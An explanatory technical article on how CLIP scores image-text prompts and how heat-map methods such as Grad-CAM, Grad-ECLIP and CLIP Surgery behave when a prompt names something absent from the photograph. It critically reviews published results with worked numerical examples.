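# What CLIP highlights and how it scores when the prompt names something absent from the image

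## How CLIP scores a prompt, and how its heat maps are made

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that takes an image and a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a number for how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces the model, which was trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP can sort photographs into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by scoring each photograph against the categories' names.

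The score is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the photograph produced it. Researchers therefore draw heat maps, overlays that show how much each region of the image contributed to the score for one prompt. For the prompt "dog" and a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a useful map is bright on the dog and dark on the grass. Linking a word to the region it describes is called grounding.

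The results are harder to interpret when the prompt names something absent from the photograph, such as a cat on that lawn, or a white dog when the dog is black. CLIP still returns a score, and the heat-map method still returns a map. Neither has a built-in way to reject the prompt. The conclusions we can draw from the score and the map depend on how each is produced.

### Two encoders and one cosine

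CLIP consists of two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder splits a text into word fragments, or tokens, and uses its output at the marker that ends the text as the vector for the whole of it. A final projection brings both vectors to the same length, and the matching score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(I, T) = (F_I · F_T) / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

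F_I is the image vector and F_T is the text vector. The numerator is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP combines the outputs of its two encoders only in this dot product. The vector for "white horse" is therefore the same whatever the picture shows, and CLIP never compares "white" with one part of the image and "horse" with another.

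To classify an image, Radford and colleagues score it against a list of prompts such as "A photo of a dog." They multiply each cosine by a scale that the model learned in training, capped at 100, then use a softmax to convert the results into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scaled cosines, so the probabilities don't show how high the cosines were. At a scale of 100, cosines of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.22 for "cat" become probabilities of about 95% and 5%, and so do cosines of 0.15 and 0.12. If "dog" and "cat" were the only prompts, their probabilities would add up to 100% even for a photograph of a car. The cosines might be lower for the car, but CLIP comes with no threshold below which a thing counts as absent.

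### What the wrong texts look like in training

Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together by contrastive training. Each step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and scores every image against every text. Training raises the scores of the N real pairs and lowers those of the N² − N wrong pairings. For image number i the loss is

L_i = −log( exp(k·S(I_i, T_i)) / Σ_j exp(k·S(I_i, T_j)) )

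where k is the learned scale and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. A mirror-image loss does the same for each text over all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, one step involves about 1.07 billion wrong pairings.

Nearly all of these wrong answers are easy to rule out, because they are captions of other images. If the image is a brown horse in a field, the other captions might describe pizzas and football matches, and the word "horse" is usually enough to identify the right one. The coat colour would matter if the batch also contained the caption "a white horse in a field", but that happens only by chance. Radford and colleagues gathered their data with 500,000 search queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. By a rough calculation, a random batch therefore holds, on average, fewer than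 two pairs from any one query. Horses presumably turn up under other queries too, so a batch may contain more horse captions, but those describe different photographs and tend to differ in more than one word.

The mix of samples in a batch affects what a model learns. *No Captions, No Problem* (2024), a paper on extending CLIP to 3D data, explains that when the samples are very different, matching them is easy and the model learns less detailed features. Similar samples force it to learn finer ones. Researchers call similar but wrong samples hard negatives. A hard negative caption is a caption made false by a single plausible change, such as replacing one object.

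In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed how little detail the matching task requires. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photo collections, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the", and had CLIP and other models match captions to images as before. Most models lost only a little accuracy. In a separate test, the models had to choose between a true caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Contrastive training is itself a matching task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that a model can do well at it without learning which word belongs with which. The shuffling experiment supports this but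 does not prove it, because it used two test collections and not the 400 million pairs of the original training.

Anyone who wants hard negative captions in training has to add them deliberately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in a CLIP variant called NegCLIP. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives its loss, which compares each image in a batch of B pairs with the B ordinary captions and B more with their words shuffled or swapped. This doubles the number of terms in the denominator. A language model can write subtler false captions, but *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) notes that this takes considerable computation and that the captions sometimes fail. Generating false images to go with them takes even more computation.

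### Why the map needs reconstructing

Most work on CLIP's heat maps uses versions whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer. This network cuts the picture into square patches, each 16 by 16 pixels in the common version ViT-B/16, and represents each patch by a token. It also adds a class token that belongs to no patch. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others through an operation called attention. At the end, only the class token passes through the projection to become the image vector, which serves as a summary of the picture.

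CLIP discards the final layer's patch tokens at this point. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that contrastive training doesn't use them, so nothing in training pushes the final token of a patch on the horse's head towards the text vector for "horse". *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason patch features match text poorly.

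One can still compute the cosine between each final patch token and the text, then colour each patch by its score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that such maps tend to be reversed, with the background brighter than the object. They attribute this to attention layers that connect a patch with unrelated parts of the scene, because training never supervised those connections.

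In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch on COCO photographs, in which boxes mark the objects. They looked for the patch that best matched each object's name. With the final patch tokens of ViT-B/16, that patch lay inside the object's box in only 19.9% of cases. When they averaged the tokens inside a box and picked the closest category name, the name was right 11.3% of the time. The average response was slightly higher outside the box than inside it. A larger version, ViT-L/14, did worse on all three measures.

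CLIP does contain information about location. In the last attention layer, the class token receives the sum of contributions from all the patches, and Liu and colleagues compared these contributions with the text instead. The best-matching patch then lay inside the box in 65.7% of cases, and the category was right in 43.1%. Much of the damage to the patch tokens occurs one step later, when the network adds the attention layer's output back to each token's earlier state. It is therefore possible to map what produced the score, but only by going back into the network and tracing what each patch contributed to the class token.

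### The Grad-CAM recipe

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) devised the best-known way of doing this. They designed it for image classifiers, before CLIP existed, but it works for any output that has a gradient, including CLIP's matching score. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) describe the procedure for CLIP as follows.

1. Run the image and the prompt through CLIP to get the score S, and record the activations A of one chosen layer. These form a grid of H by W positions with C numbers, or channels, at each.
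2. Compute the gradient ∂S/∂A, which gives the change in the score for a small increase in each activation.
3. Average the gradient over all positions, so that each channel c gets a single weight: α_c = (1/HW) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_ij^c.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels at every position, and set negative sums to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_c α_c A^c).

The result is a coarse grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture.

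Suppose a layer has only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A patch with activations 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 and is highlighted. A patch with activations 0.5 and 3 gets 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35. The last step turns this into 0, so on the map the patch looks the same as one with no bearing on the prompt.

Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero in this last step because they wanted to locate an object that the classifier had named, and those values probably belonged to other objects in the picture. Without the step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well. This reasoning applies less well to a false prompt, since the zeroed values may include the evidence that the prompt is false.

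A bright patch on the map for "cat" doesn't show that CLIP found a cat, because brightness is relative to the other values in the same map. Li and colleagues rescale each similarity map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues keep whatever exceeds 15% of the map's own maximum. Under either convention, a map with any variation has a brightest region, even if the score is poor.

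Another difficulty in moving Grad-CAM from classifiers to CLIP is that the final patch tokens don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore apply Grad-CAM one layer earlier. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe taking activations and gradients from the final MLP layer (the MLP is the part of each block that follows attention). If they mean the MLP in the last block, only the class token has a gradient there, so it is unclear how the average in step 3 would work.

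How well a heat map locates an object depends heavily on the method used to make it. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a map's brightest point falls on the named object, using 12,419 ImageNet photographs that contain it. The rate was 18% for Grad-CAM and 89% for their own method, Grad-ECLIP, which starts from what the patches pass to the class token. A Grad-CAM map that highlights an odd place for a false prompt is therefore weak evidence about CLIP unless Grad-CAM does well on a true prompt for the same image.

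### Four ways for a prompt to be wrong

Prompts can fail to match an image in quite different ways, and there is no reason to expect CLIP to treat them alike.

- The object is absent: the prompt is "bicycle" and the photograph shows only horses.
- The object is present but the attribute is not. Zhao and colleagues use "white horse" for a photograph of several horses, none of them white.
- Both parts are present, but on different objects. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues give CLIP the prompt "a green square" for an image of a red square and a green circle. The failure to assign each attribute to the object that has it is a failure of binding, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines as the ability to link attributes correctly to their objects.
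- The combination makes no sense, as with "feed skis", another of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, for a photograph that does contain skis.

Except for the nonsensical combination, the kind of error depends on the image as much as on the words. For example, if a white dog stood among the horses, "white horse" would become a binding problem.

A blank heat map seems right for the bicycle but doubtful for "white horse". The horses fit half of that prompt, and if they raised the score, a map that highlights them is accurate, because the map explains the score, which may be high even for a false prompt.

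The two questions for each of these prompts are where the heat map falls and how the matching score compares with the score for a prompt that does fit the same image. They need separate answers because the map for "white horse" could fall on the horses whether or not the score dropped.

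## "White horse" where no horse is white: mismatched phrases against the base word

For photographs of horses that aren't white, Zhao and colleagues found that the prompt "white horse" produces almost the same map as "horse" and usually scores only a little lower. A large change in either the map or the score could serve as a warning that a word in the prompt is false. They infer that CLIP separates a phrase into its words and adds up their effects. The observation is fairly secure for the prompts they tried, but the inference is harder to assess because some of the addition follows from the formula for the maps.

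### From the matching score to a Grad-ECLIP map

Their method, Grad-ECLIP, first appeared in a conference paper, *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024). It works on the last attention layer of the image encoder, where the class token collects information from the patches. Each patch i supplies two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the class token supplies a third, the query q. The similarity between q and k_i determines how much weight patch i receives, and v_i is the content that the patch passes on. The output of the layer for the class token is a weighted sum:

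o = Σ_i a_i v_i, where a_i = softmax_i(q·k_i / √C)

C is the number of channels in each vector. The network adds o to the class token's earlier state and turns the result into the image vector. Zhao and colleagues treat the steps that produce the image vector as roughly linear, so they can write it as a sum of contributions, one from each layer, and the matching score as a sum of partial scores. For image maps they keep only the last layer's contribution, because the earlier layers carry less information about meaning and made the maps noisier.

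They then divide that contribution among the patches:

1. Compute the gradient of the score S with respect to o. This gives each channel c a weight, w_c = ∂S/∂o_c, which is positive if a small increase in the channel would raise the score for this prompt. Unlike Grad-CAM, the method doesn't average over positions, because o belongs to the class token alone.
2. Multiply each patch's value vector by these weights and add up the channels: g_i = Σ_c w_c v_ic.
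3. Give each patch a spatial weight λ_i by rescaling the similarities q·k_i so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
4. Multiply the two and set negative results to zero: H_i = ReLU(λ_i g_i).

The first two steps come from a linear approximation. If S ≈ Σ_c w_c o_c, the weights that reproduce the slope of the score are its gradient. Substituting the weighted sum for o gives

S ≈ Σ_i a_i Σ_c w_c v_ic = Σ_i a_i g_i

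so the share of patch i is a_i g_i. Step 3 departs from this by replacing a_i with λ_i. Zhao and colleagues made the change because the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, and maps that used a_i looked the same as a plot of the raw attention. With λ_i more patches show up, but the values in the map no longer sum to an approximation of the score.

*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) shows that g_i is also the rate at which the score would rise if patch i received more attention. The score depends on a_i through o, so the chain rule gives ∂S/∂a_i = Σ_c (∂S/∂o_c) v_ic, which is g_i. The paper argues that the maps rely too heavily on g_i and show where more attention would raise the score rather than where the attention went. On this reading, bright horses on the map for "white horse" mean that more attention to the horses would raise the score, which can easily be true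 when no horse is white.

### Horses, skis and sheep

In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues based their argument on example pictures. In one photograph, the map for "toy" covers all three toys, and adding a colour word to the prompt makes the matching toy stand out. For "young horse", all the horses stay bright, and the young one becomes brighter. Verbs have a similar effect. Adding "stand" highlights a person's legs as well as the skis, and adding "feed" highlights people's hands as well as the sheep.

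When the phrase doesn't fit the image, the map still mainly highlights the noun's object: the horses for "white horse", the skis for "feed skis" and the sheep for "stand on sheep". The word "white" alone highlights nothing in the photograph of the horses. Grad-ECLIP can produce a blank map like this if g_i is zero or negative at every patch with nonzero weight, because step 4 then sets the whole map to zero.

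A later revision adds an experiment on 60 photographs, which Zhao and colleagues drew at random from the COCO validation set. For each photograph they chose three words:

- a base word for something in the picture, such as "horse";
- a matched word, a modifier or verb that is true of the picture, such as "young";
- a mismatched word, one that is false of it, such as "white".

Adding each of the other two words to the base word, "horse", gives a matched phrase, "young horse", and a mismatched phrase, "white horse". The added words are adjectives for half of the photographs and verbs for the other half.

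If CLIP adds words, the map for a phrase should look like the sum of the maps for its words. Zhao and colleagues compared the phrase map with this sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, regardless of overall brightness. They also tried combining the word maps by multiplying them and by taking the larger value at each position. The average similarities were as follows.

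| Combination of the word maps | Matched, adjective + noun | Matched, verb + noun | Mismatched, adjective + noun | Mismatched, verb + noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Larger value | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

If a region had to match both words to appear on a Grad-ECLIP phrase map, multiplying the two words' maps would be the right way to combine them. For "white horse", this would remove the horses, since the map for "white" doesn't highlight them. The products' low similarity to the phrase maps, particularly for mismatched phrases, is good evidence that a region doesn't have to match the whole phrase to be highlighted.

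The evidence for the sum in particular is weaker. The sum outperforms the larger value by at most 0.016. This difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), so it is probably real, but both rules describe the maps almost equally well.

### The missing comparison with the noun

Zhao and colleagues leave a simpler rule out of this comparison, which is that the map for a phrase is the same as the map for its noun. They report similarities for sums, products and larger values, but no average for the base word's map alone.

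For mismatched phrases, the base word's map alone may well match or beat the sum. The paper compares each phrase's map with its base word's map in a separate plot and describes the similarity for mismatched phrases as near 1. The sum reaches 0.948 for mismatched adjectives, but "near 1" is too vague to show which is higher. In the "white horse" example, the two rules give the same result, because adding a blank map to the map for "horse" leaves it unchanged.

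Matched phrases look like a fairer test, since "young" does have a region of its own. But cosine similarity is a blunt measure here. Suppose that the map for "horse" has the value 1 on an adult horse, 1 on a young horse and 0 on the grass, and that "young" adds 0.5 on the young horse. (These numbers are invented.) The sum is then 1, 1.5 and 0. Its similarity to the map for "horse" is

(1×1 + 1×1.5) / (√2 × √3.25) ≈ 0.98

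The young horse is 50% brighter than the adult, which a viewer would notice. Yet the noun's map alone scores 0.98, as high as the table's averages for matched phrases. A similarity of 0.975 for the sum therefore doesn't show that the modifier contributed anything.

A better test would report the similarity for the noun's map alone, then measure how much adding the modifier's map increases it. One could also replace the modifier's map with the map of an unrelated word. If "horse" plus "Tuesday" resembled "young horse" nearly as closely as "horse" plus "young" did, the similarity would come from the noun and from whatever the maps for one photograph have in common. Those maps all share the spatial weights λ_i, which depend only on the image.

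### Addition in the formula

The equations raise a further difficulty. Let t be the text vector scaled to length 1, and let f be the image vector F_I scaled in the same way. The score is then S = f·t. By the chain rule the channel weights are

w = Jᵀ(t − S f) / ‖F_I‖

where J describes how the image vector responds to small changes in o. Nothing in f, J or ‖F_I‖ depends on the prompt, and S is itself proportional to t. The weights are therefore linear in the text vector, and so is λ_i g_i, the map before the last step. If the text encoder places "white horse" at the sum of "white" and "horse", apart from its length, then the unrectified map for the phrase must be the sum of the two word maps, apart from its overall brightness.

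This would hold for any image and any image encoder, including an untrained one. The addition in the maps can show that the text encoder comes close to adding word vectors. It isn't evidence that CLIP compares each word with the picture separately, which CLIP's design rules out.

The last step of the method, the ReLU, makes the addition inexact because it sets negative values to 0. Suppose a patch on a brown horse has a value of 0.5 for "horse" and −0.2 for "white". The map for the phrase would have 0.3 there, but the two separate maps would add up to 0.5 because the ReLU replaces the −0.2 with 0. False words presumably produce more negative values than true ones, which may partly explain why the similarity is lowest for mismatched adjectives.

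The same arithmetic explains how a false word can lower the score while the map looks unchanged. If "horse" gave every patch on the horses 0.5 and "white" took 0.2 off each, the phrase would leave them all at 0.3. Those patches would be dimmer by the same amount, but cosine similarity and the usual rescaling of heat maps both remove overall brightness, so the drop would not show.

### One attention head instead of twelve

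The maps also come from a slightly altered CLIP. Zhao and colleagues mostly use ViT-B/16, whose attention layers split the channels among 12 heads, each with its own softmax. To make the maps, they run the last layer with a single head over all the channels, which gave cleaner maps of the object. With 12 heads, the maps also picked up some of the surroundings, and maps for the individual heads highlighted different regions, some of them outside the named object.

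Cui and Fan object that this explains a different model. They scored all four combinations of two images and their texts. The original CLIP gave the correct pairs 29.10 and 35.06, and the swapped pairs 16.26 and 14.11 (apparently the cosine times 100). The altered model, with one head in the last layer, gave the correct pairs 17.55 and 17.50, and the swapped pairs 22.53 and 15.71, so it scored one of the images higher with the wrong text than with its own. The Grad-ECLIP maps still looked good, and Cui and Fan conclude that the maps look better than the model performs.

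They also object to the spatial weights. They say that the method scales q and the keys to length 1 before comparing them, and that this can reverse the order of two patches. In their example, q is (1, 0) and the keys are (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). The original attention scores the first patch 0.8 and the second 1.414. After scaling, the similarities are 0.8 and about 0.71, so the first patch ranks higher. With only these two patches, the rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 would then give the second a weight of 0.

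Cui and Fan have a stake in this comparison, since they wrote the paper after reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. Still, the results show that the altered model can be much worse at matching. Grad-ECLIP did best overall when Zhao and colleagues tested several methods by removing and inserting the highlighted pixels, so its maps do pick out regions that matter to CLIP. But those tests used class names and real captions, and they don't establish that the maps are equally reliable for deliberately false phrases.

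The maps before the ReLU are linear in the text vector whichever model produces them, so they would add up just as well in a model that matches images and texts badly. Good additivity in the maps therefore isn't evidence that the altered, single-head model works well. That model's failures also don't count against the additivity of CLIP's text encoder.

### What the scores show

The matching scores are a better test because the two explanations predict different scores. Zhao and colleagues divide the score of each word or phrase by the score of the base word for the same image, so "horse" has a relative score of 1. If CLIP responded only to the noun, "white horse" and "young horse" would both have relative scores of about 1.

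Mismatched words alone usually scored below the base word. Mismatched phrases usually scored above the mismatched word and slightly below the base word. Most matched phrases scored above the base word.

An example with invented numbers shows what addition would predict. Let the photograph score 0.26 with "horse", 0.20 with "white" and 0.24 with "young", and let the text vectors of the two modifiers each have a cosine of 0.7 with that of "horse". If all the word vectors have length 1, adding two of them gives a vector of length √(1 + 1 + 2×0.7) ≈ 1.84. The score of the sum, scaled back to length 1, is

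- "white horse": (0.26 + 0.20) / 1.84 ≈ 0.25
- "young horse": (0.26 + 0.24) / 1.84 ≈ 0.27

The relative scores are about 0.96 and 1.04, which fits the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe. "White" alone matches the photograph poorly, with a relative score of 0.77, but the full phrase scores only 4% lower than the base word.

It may seem odd that "young" raises the score even though it fits the image less well than "horse" does. The reason is that the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 2, so dividing by its length gives more than the average of the two scores. In general, if r is the relative score of the modifier and c its cosine with the base word, the relative score of the phrase is

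(1 + r) / √(2 + 2c)

A modifier raises the score whenever r is greater than √(2 + 2c) − 1, which is about 0.84 when c is 0.7. This condition does not test whether the modifier is true of the image. If the cosine between "white" and "horse" were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the threshold would drop to 0.73 and "white horse" would score about 0.266, slightly above "horse".

The small drop can still be enough for CLIP to choose the right phrase when it is given both. With the scale of 100 that CLIP uses for classification, scores of 0.27 for "young horse" and 0.25 for "white horse" become probabilities of about 90% and 10%. But a score of 0.25 for "white horse" on its own is little evidence that the phrase is false, because "horse" alone would score nearly the same.

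Matched phrases tend to score higher than the base word, and their scores rise with the matched word's score (linear regression, R² = 0.61, p < 0.001). True modifiers evidently contribute to the score, which fits addition but not pure noun-following.

For mismatched phrases, R² is 0.11. The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the score of "white" is a poor predictor of the score of "white horse", and Zhao and colleagues call the value extremely low. If CLIP added the words exactly, and if c were the same for every pair of words, R² would be 1. The rule they propose therefore works worst on the phrases where they use it to explain a failure.

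CLIP's text vector doesn't depend on the image, so "white" has the same weight in it whether the horse is white or brown. The difference between 0.61 and 0.11 therefore can't come from CLIP ignoring modifiers that turn out to be false. The mismatched phrases use different words, some in combinations as strange as "feed skis", and the text encoder may treat those less additively. The mismatched words may also have all scored about equally badly, and such a narrow range of word scores would lower R² even if addition were a good rule. The slope of the regression line would be more informative, because a narrow range affects it less and, if addition holds, it should be 1/√(2 + 2c), or about 0.54 when c is 0.7. A slope near zero would suggest that the phrase's score depends mainly on the noun.

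With 60 photographs, both R² values are rough. If each regression used all 60, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.29 for mismatched phrases and 0.43 to 0.75 for matched ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is less clear how far the result extends to other words, because Zhao and colleagues chose these by hand. Their scatter plots also combine two different kinds of error, a colour that no horse in the picture has and a verb that makes no sense with its noun.

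They acknowledge that a small set of examples reduces the credibility of their conclusions, that no explanation method is completely faithful to the model, and that better methods may lead to different interpretations. The first two caveats apply fully to the maps. The scores don't depend on a heat map, so the main concern for them is the small sample. Zhao and colleagues describe the single head as a setting for the maps, and if the scores come from the ordinary CLIP, Cui and Fan's objection doesn't apply to the scores.

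### How additive the text vectors are

The case for addition rests on the text encoder, so the most direct check is to compare text vectors without images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) computes the cosine between a phrase's vector and the sum of the vectors of its two words. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is almost perfectly additive, with a cosine near 1. BERT, a language model in which every word affects the representation of the others, reaches 0.79. CLIP-type text encoders come close to Word2Vec. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) uses a different method and similarly finds that the vectors of composite concepts are often approximately sums of one vector per component.

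These results support Zhao and colleagues, with two reservations. First, the example phrase in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* is "duck, pond", which names two things side by side, and an adjective and its noun might combine differently. Second, a phrase vector could look highly additive even if the modifier had little influence on it. In the invented example, where the two words have a cosine of 0.7, their exact sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with "horse" alone. The comparison with BERT eases this second concern somewhat by showing that high values aren't automatic.

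Scores can be far from additive even when the text vectors are nearly additive. Suppose the vector for "white horse" has a cosine of 0.95 with the sum of its word vectors. Its component perpendicular to that sum has length √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. If the image vector has a cosine of 0.25 with the sum, the additive part of the score is 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24. A cosine of 0.1 between the image vector and the perpendicular component raises the score to about 0.27, and a cosine of −0.1 lowers it to about 0.21. This range is wider than the gap between the scores for "horse" and "white", so small departures from addition in the text encoder might account for much of the scatter behind the R² of 0.11.

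The part of a phrase's vector that is not a sum of its word vectors may also contain useful information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* finds that a linear classifier can tell which attribute goes with which object from CLIP's text vectors alone, and likewise from its image vectors. A simple sum of word vectors could not hold this information, because it would be the same for any word order. The paper attributes the bag-of-words behavior to how the text and image vectors are matched. A linear transformation of the text vectors, which it calls LABCLIP, recovers part of what the ordinary cosine misses. "CLIP splits the phrase into words" therefore overstates what the text encoder does, but it is closer to the truth for the matching score, which behaves for many phrases as if only the words counted.

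### False details that raise the score

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* reports a larger test of how the score changes when a false detail is added to a true text. Each comparison starts with a short, correct description of an image. A language model then adds one plausible but false detail, either another thing ("a log" becomes "a log and zebras") or a relation between things. The researchers checked the 1,437 comparisons by hand. The short description should score higher than the longer one.

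In 509 comparisons using COCO photographs, CLIP preferred the correct description 34.0% of the time, and the description with the false addition scored at least as well in the rest. CLIP preferred the correct description in 40.2% of cases when the addition was a thing and 27.8% when it was a relation. The overall figure was 28.6% when a different language model wrote the false additions and 36.1% with photographs from another collection, so the result doesn't depend on one language model or one set of photographs.

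This differs from the result on the 60 photographs, where a mismatched phrase usually scored a little below the base word, but the formula for adding vectors allows both. A modifier lowers the score when it fits the image badly enough, as "white" does at a cosine of 0.7, and raises it when it fits a little better or points further from the base word's direction. The language models were asked for details that are plausible in the image's context, and such details probably raise the score more often than "feed" does beside "skis". The half-truths are also whole noun phrases or relations rather than single modifiers, and the model is mostly ViT-B/32, which has coarser patches.

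Text length could also affect the score. CLIP learned from captions, so a longer text may score higher because it looks more like a caption, even if the extra words are false. "White horse" could outscore "horse" for this reason. Comparing "white horse" with a true phrase of the same form, such as "young horse", avoids this problem.

A model with two encoders and one cosine doesn't have to be additive in this way. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* also trains a variant called CS-CLIP on pairs such as "brown horse" and "white horse", where only one is true of the image. The architecture and scoring stay the same, but the share of correct preferences on the COCO comparisons rises from 34.0% to 76.4%. For false things, retraining only the text encoder worked about as well as retraining both encoders (74.4% against 73.6%). For false relations, it did much worse (50.6% against 79.2%).

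## An empty prompt: how much of a heat map depends on the text

Some parts of a photograph light up on CLIP's heat maps for almost any prompt. If the map for "bicycle" is bright on a fence and there is no bicycle, the word may have had little effect on that brightness. A simple check is to draw the map for an empty prompt and see whether the fence is still bright. Li and colleagues drew such maps while developing CLIP Surgery, a method that changes how CLIP processes the image and then subtracts what the maps for different prompts have in common. They found that maps for true labels share many of their stray bright spots with the map for an empty prompt.

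Software often rescales each heat map's values to fill the whole colour range, which makes a faint response to an absent object look as strong as the response to one that is present.

### The map for an empty text

Li and colleagues start with the cosine maps of the final patch tokens, which tend to be reversed, with the named object darker than its surroundings. To measure this, they rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the average value outside the object from the average value inside it. A map with the object fully bright and everything else fully dark would score 100%. Plain CLIP scored below zero in all 20 combinations of five model versions and four photo collections, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%. Grad-CAM did only a little better on ViT-B/16, with scores from −11.1% to −18.9%.

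These maps favour the background, and they also have bright spots in places unrelated to the prompt. To find out where the spots come from, Li and colleagues used a text containing only the start and end markers. This empty text still gets a vector, because it has an end marker, and the vector's cosine with a patch needn't be zero. The empty text's map had much the same spots as the maps for labels that correctly described the picture.

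Li and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP has learned to recognise a huge number of things, and the name of any one of them activates only a few features. The remaining features, which they call redundant, still enter the cosine and add roughly the same noise to every map.

They also measured how far the label maps were from the empty map and from a map of zeros, and they take the result as further evidence for shared features. The map of zeros is a weak baseline. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would differ by 1/3 per patch on average, while each would differ from the map of zeros by 1/2. A better baseline would be the distance between the maps for two unrelated labels, or between a label's map and the empty map of another photograph.

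### Subtracting what the prompts share

CLIP Surgery removes the shared part in a step called feature surgery. Let p_i be the final token of patch i and t the text vector of a label, both scaled to length 1. For a list of labels, the step works as follows.

1. Multiply p_i by each label's vector, channel by channel. Adding up the products for one label would give the ordinary cosine p_i·t.
2. Score the whole image against every label and use a softmax to turn the scores into weights s_t that add up to 1.
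3. Average the products over the labels with these weights. This average is the estimate of what the labels share at patch i.
4. Subtract the average from each label's products, then add up the channels.

The procedure simplifies to

M_i(t) = p_i·(t − m), where m = Σ_t s_t t

so it amounts to subtracting an average text vector from the label's own vector before comparing it with the patch. The weights are meant to give the labels that fit the image best more influence on the average. But Li and colleagues multiply the scores by only 2 before the softmax, so a label with a cosine of 0.30 gets just 1.22 times the weight of one with 0.20, and m is close to a plain average.

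A single prompt has no list to average over, so Li and colleagues use the empty text as the reference. If e is the empty text's vector, the map becomes p_i·(t − e).

The choice of reference matters a great deal when the object is absent. Suppose the list contains only "horse" and "bicycle", and the photograph shows a horse on a lawn. Substituting the two vectors into the formula gives

- "horse": s_bicycle × p_i·(t_horse − t_bicycle)
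- "bicycle": −s_horse × p_i·(t_horse − t_bicycle)

After rescaling, one map is the exact negative of the other. If the map for "horse" is bright on the horse and dark on the lawn, the map for "bicycle" has to be bright on the lawn, even though nothing there looks like a bicycle. With a longer list, the maps are no longer exact negatives, but their weighted sum is still zero at every patch, so wherever some are negative, others must be positive. Using the empty text avoids this problem because the map for "bicycle" then doesn't depend on the other prompts.

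Subtraction also does not remove the preference for the background. On PASCAL Context photographs with ViT-B/16, the difference between object and background was −16.7% for plain CLIP and −18.2% after feature surgery alone. If the preference came entirely from features that all prompts share, subtracting them should have brought the difference close to zero. It seems that background patches respond to the object's name more strongly than the object's own patches do, even relative to other names. The empty text therefore explains the stray spots better than it explains the reversed maps.

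The other half of the method, architecture surgery, does correct the reversal. It compares value vectors with each other instead of queries with keys, so each patch draws mostly on patches that resemble it. From a chosen depth onwards, the outputs of these modified attention layers accumulate along a second path that skips the MLPs. Architecture surgery alone raised the difference to 31.2%, and adding feature surgery raised it to 34.3%.

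The second path leaves the original one intact, so CLIP's matching score doesn't change. But the patch features on the map never enter that score. A bright patch therefore shows only that its modified features resemble the text, not that it raised the score. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that only run the model forwards.

Feature surgery did help with a different task, deciding which of several labels apply to an image. Applied to the image vector instead of the patches, it raised the mean average precision on PASCAL Context from 47.1% to 52.6%. For each image, it subtracts the same amount from every label's score, so it can't change the labels' order. The gain must come from making scores more comparable between images, which suggests that the shared part distorts the scores as well as the maps.

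### Stretching a map to its own maximum

Li and colleagues rescale their maps to the 0-to-1 range as the last step, even when they have already subtracted the shared part. The example below uses invented numbers for a photograph with four patches to show how this rescaling affects the map for an absent object.

| Map | Sky | Grass | Horse | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horse", raw | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
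| "bicycle", raw | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Empty text, raw | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| "horse", own scale | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| "bicycle", own scale | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "bicycle", scale of "horse" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "bicycle" minus empty, own scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

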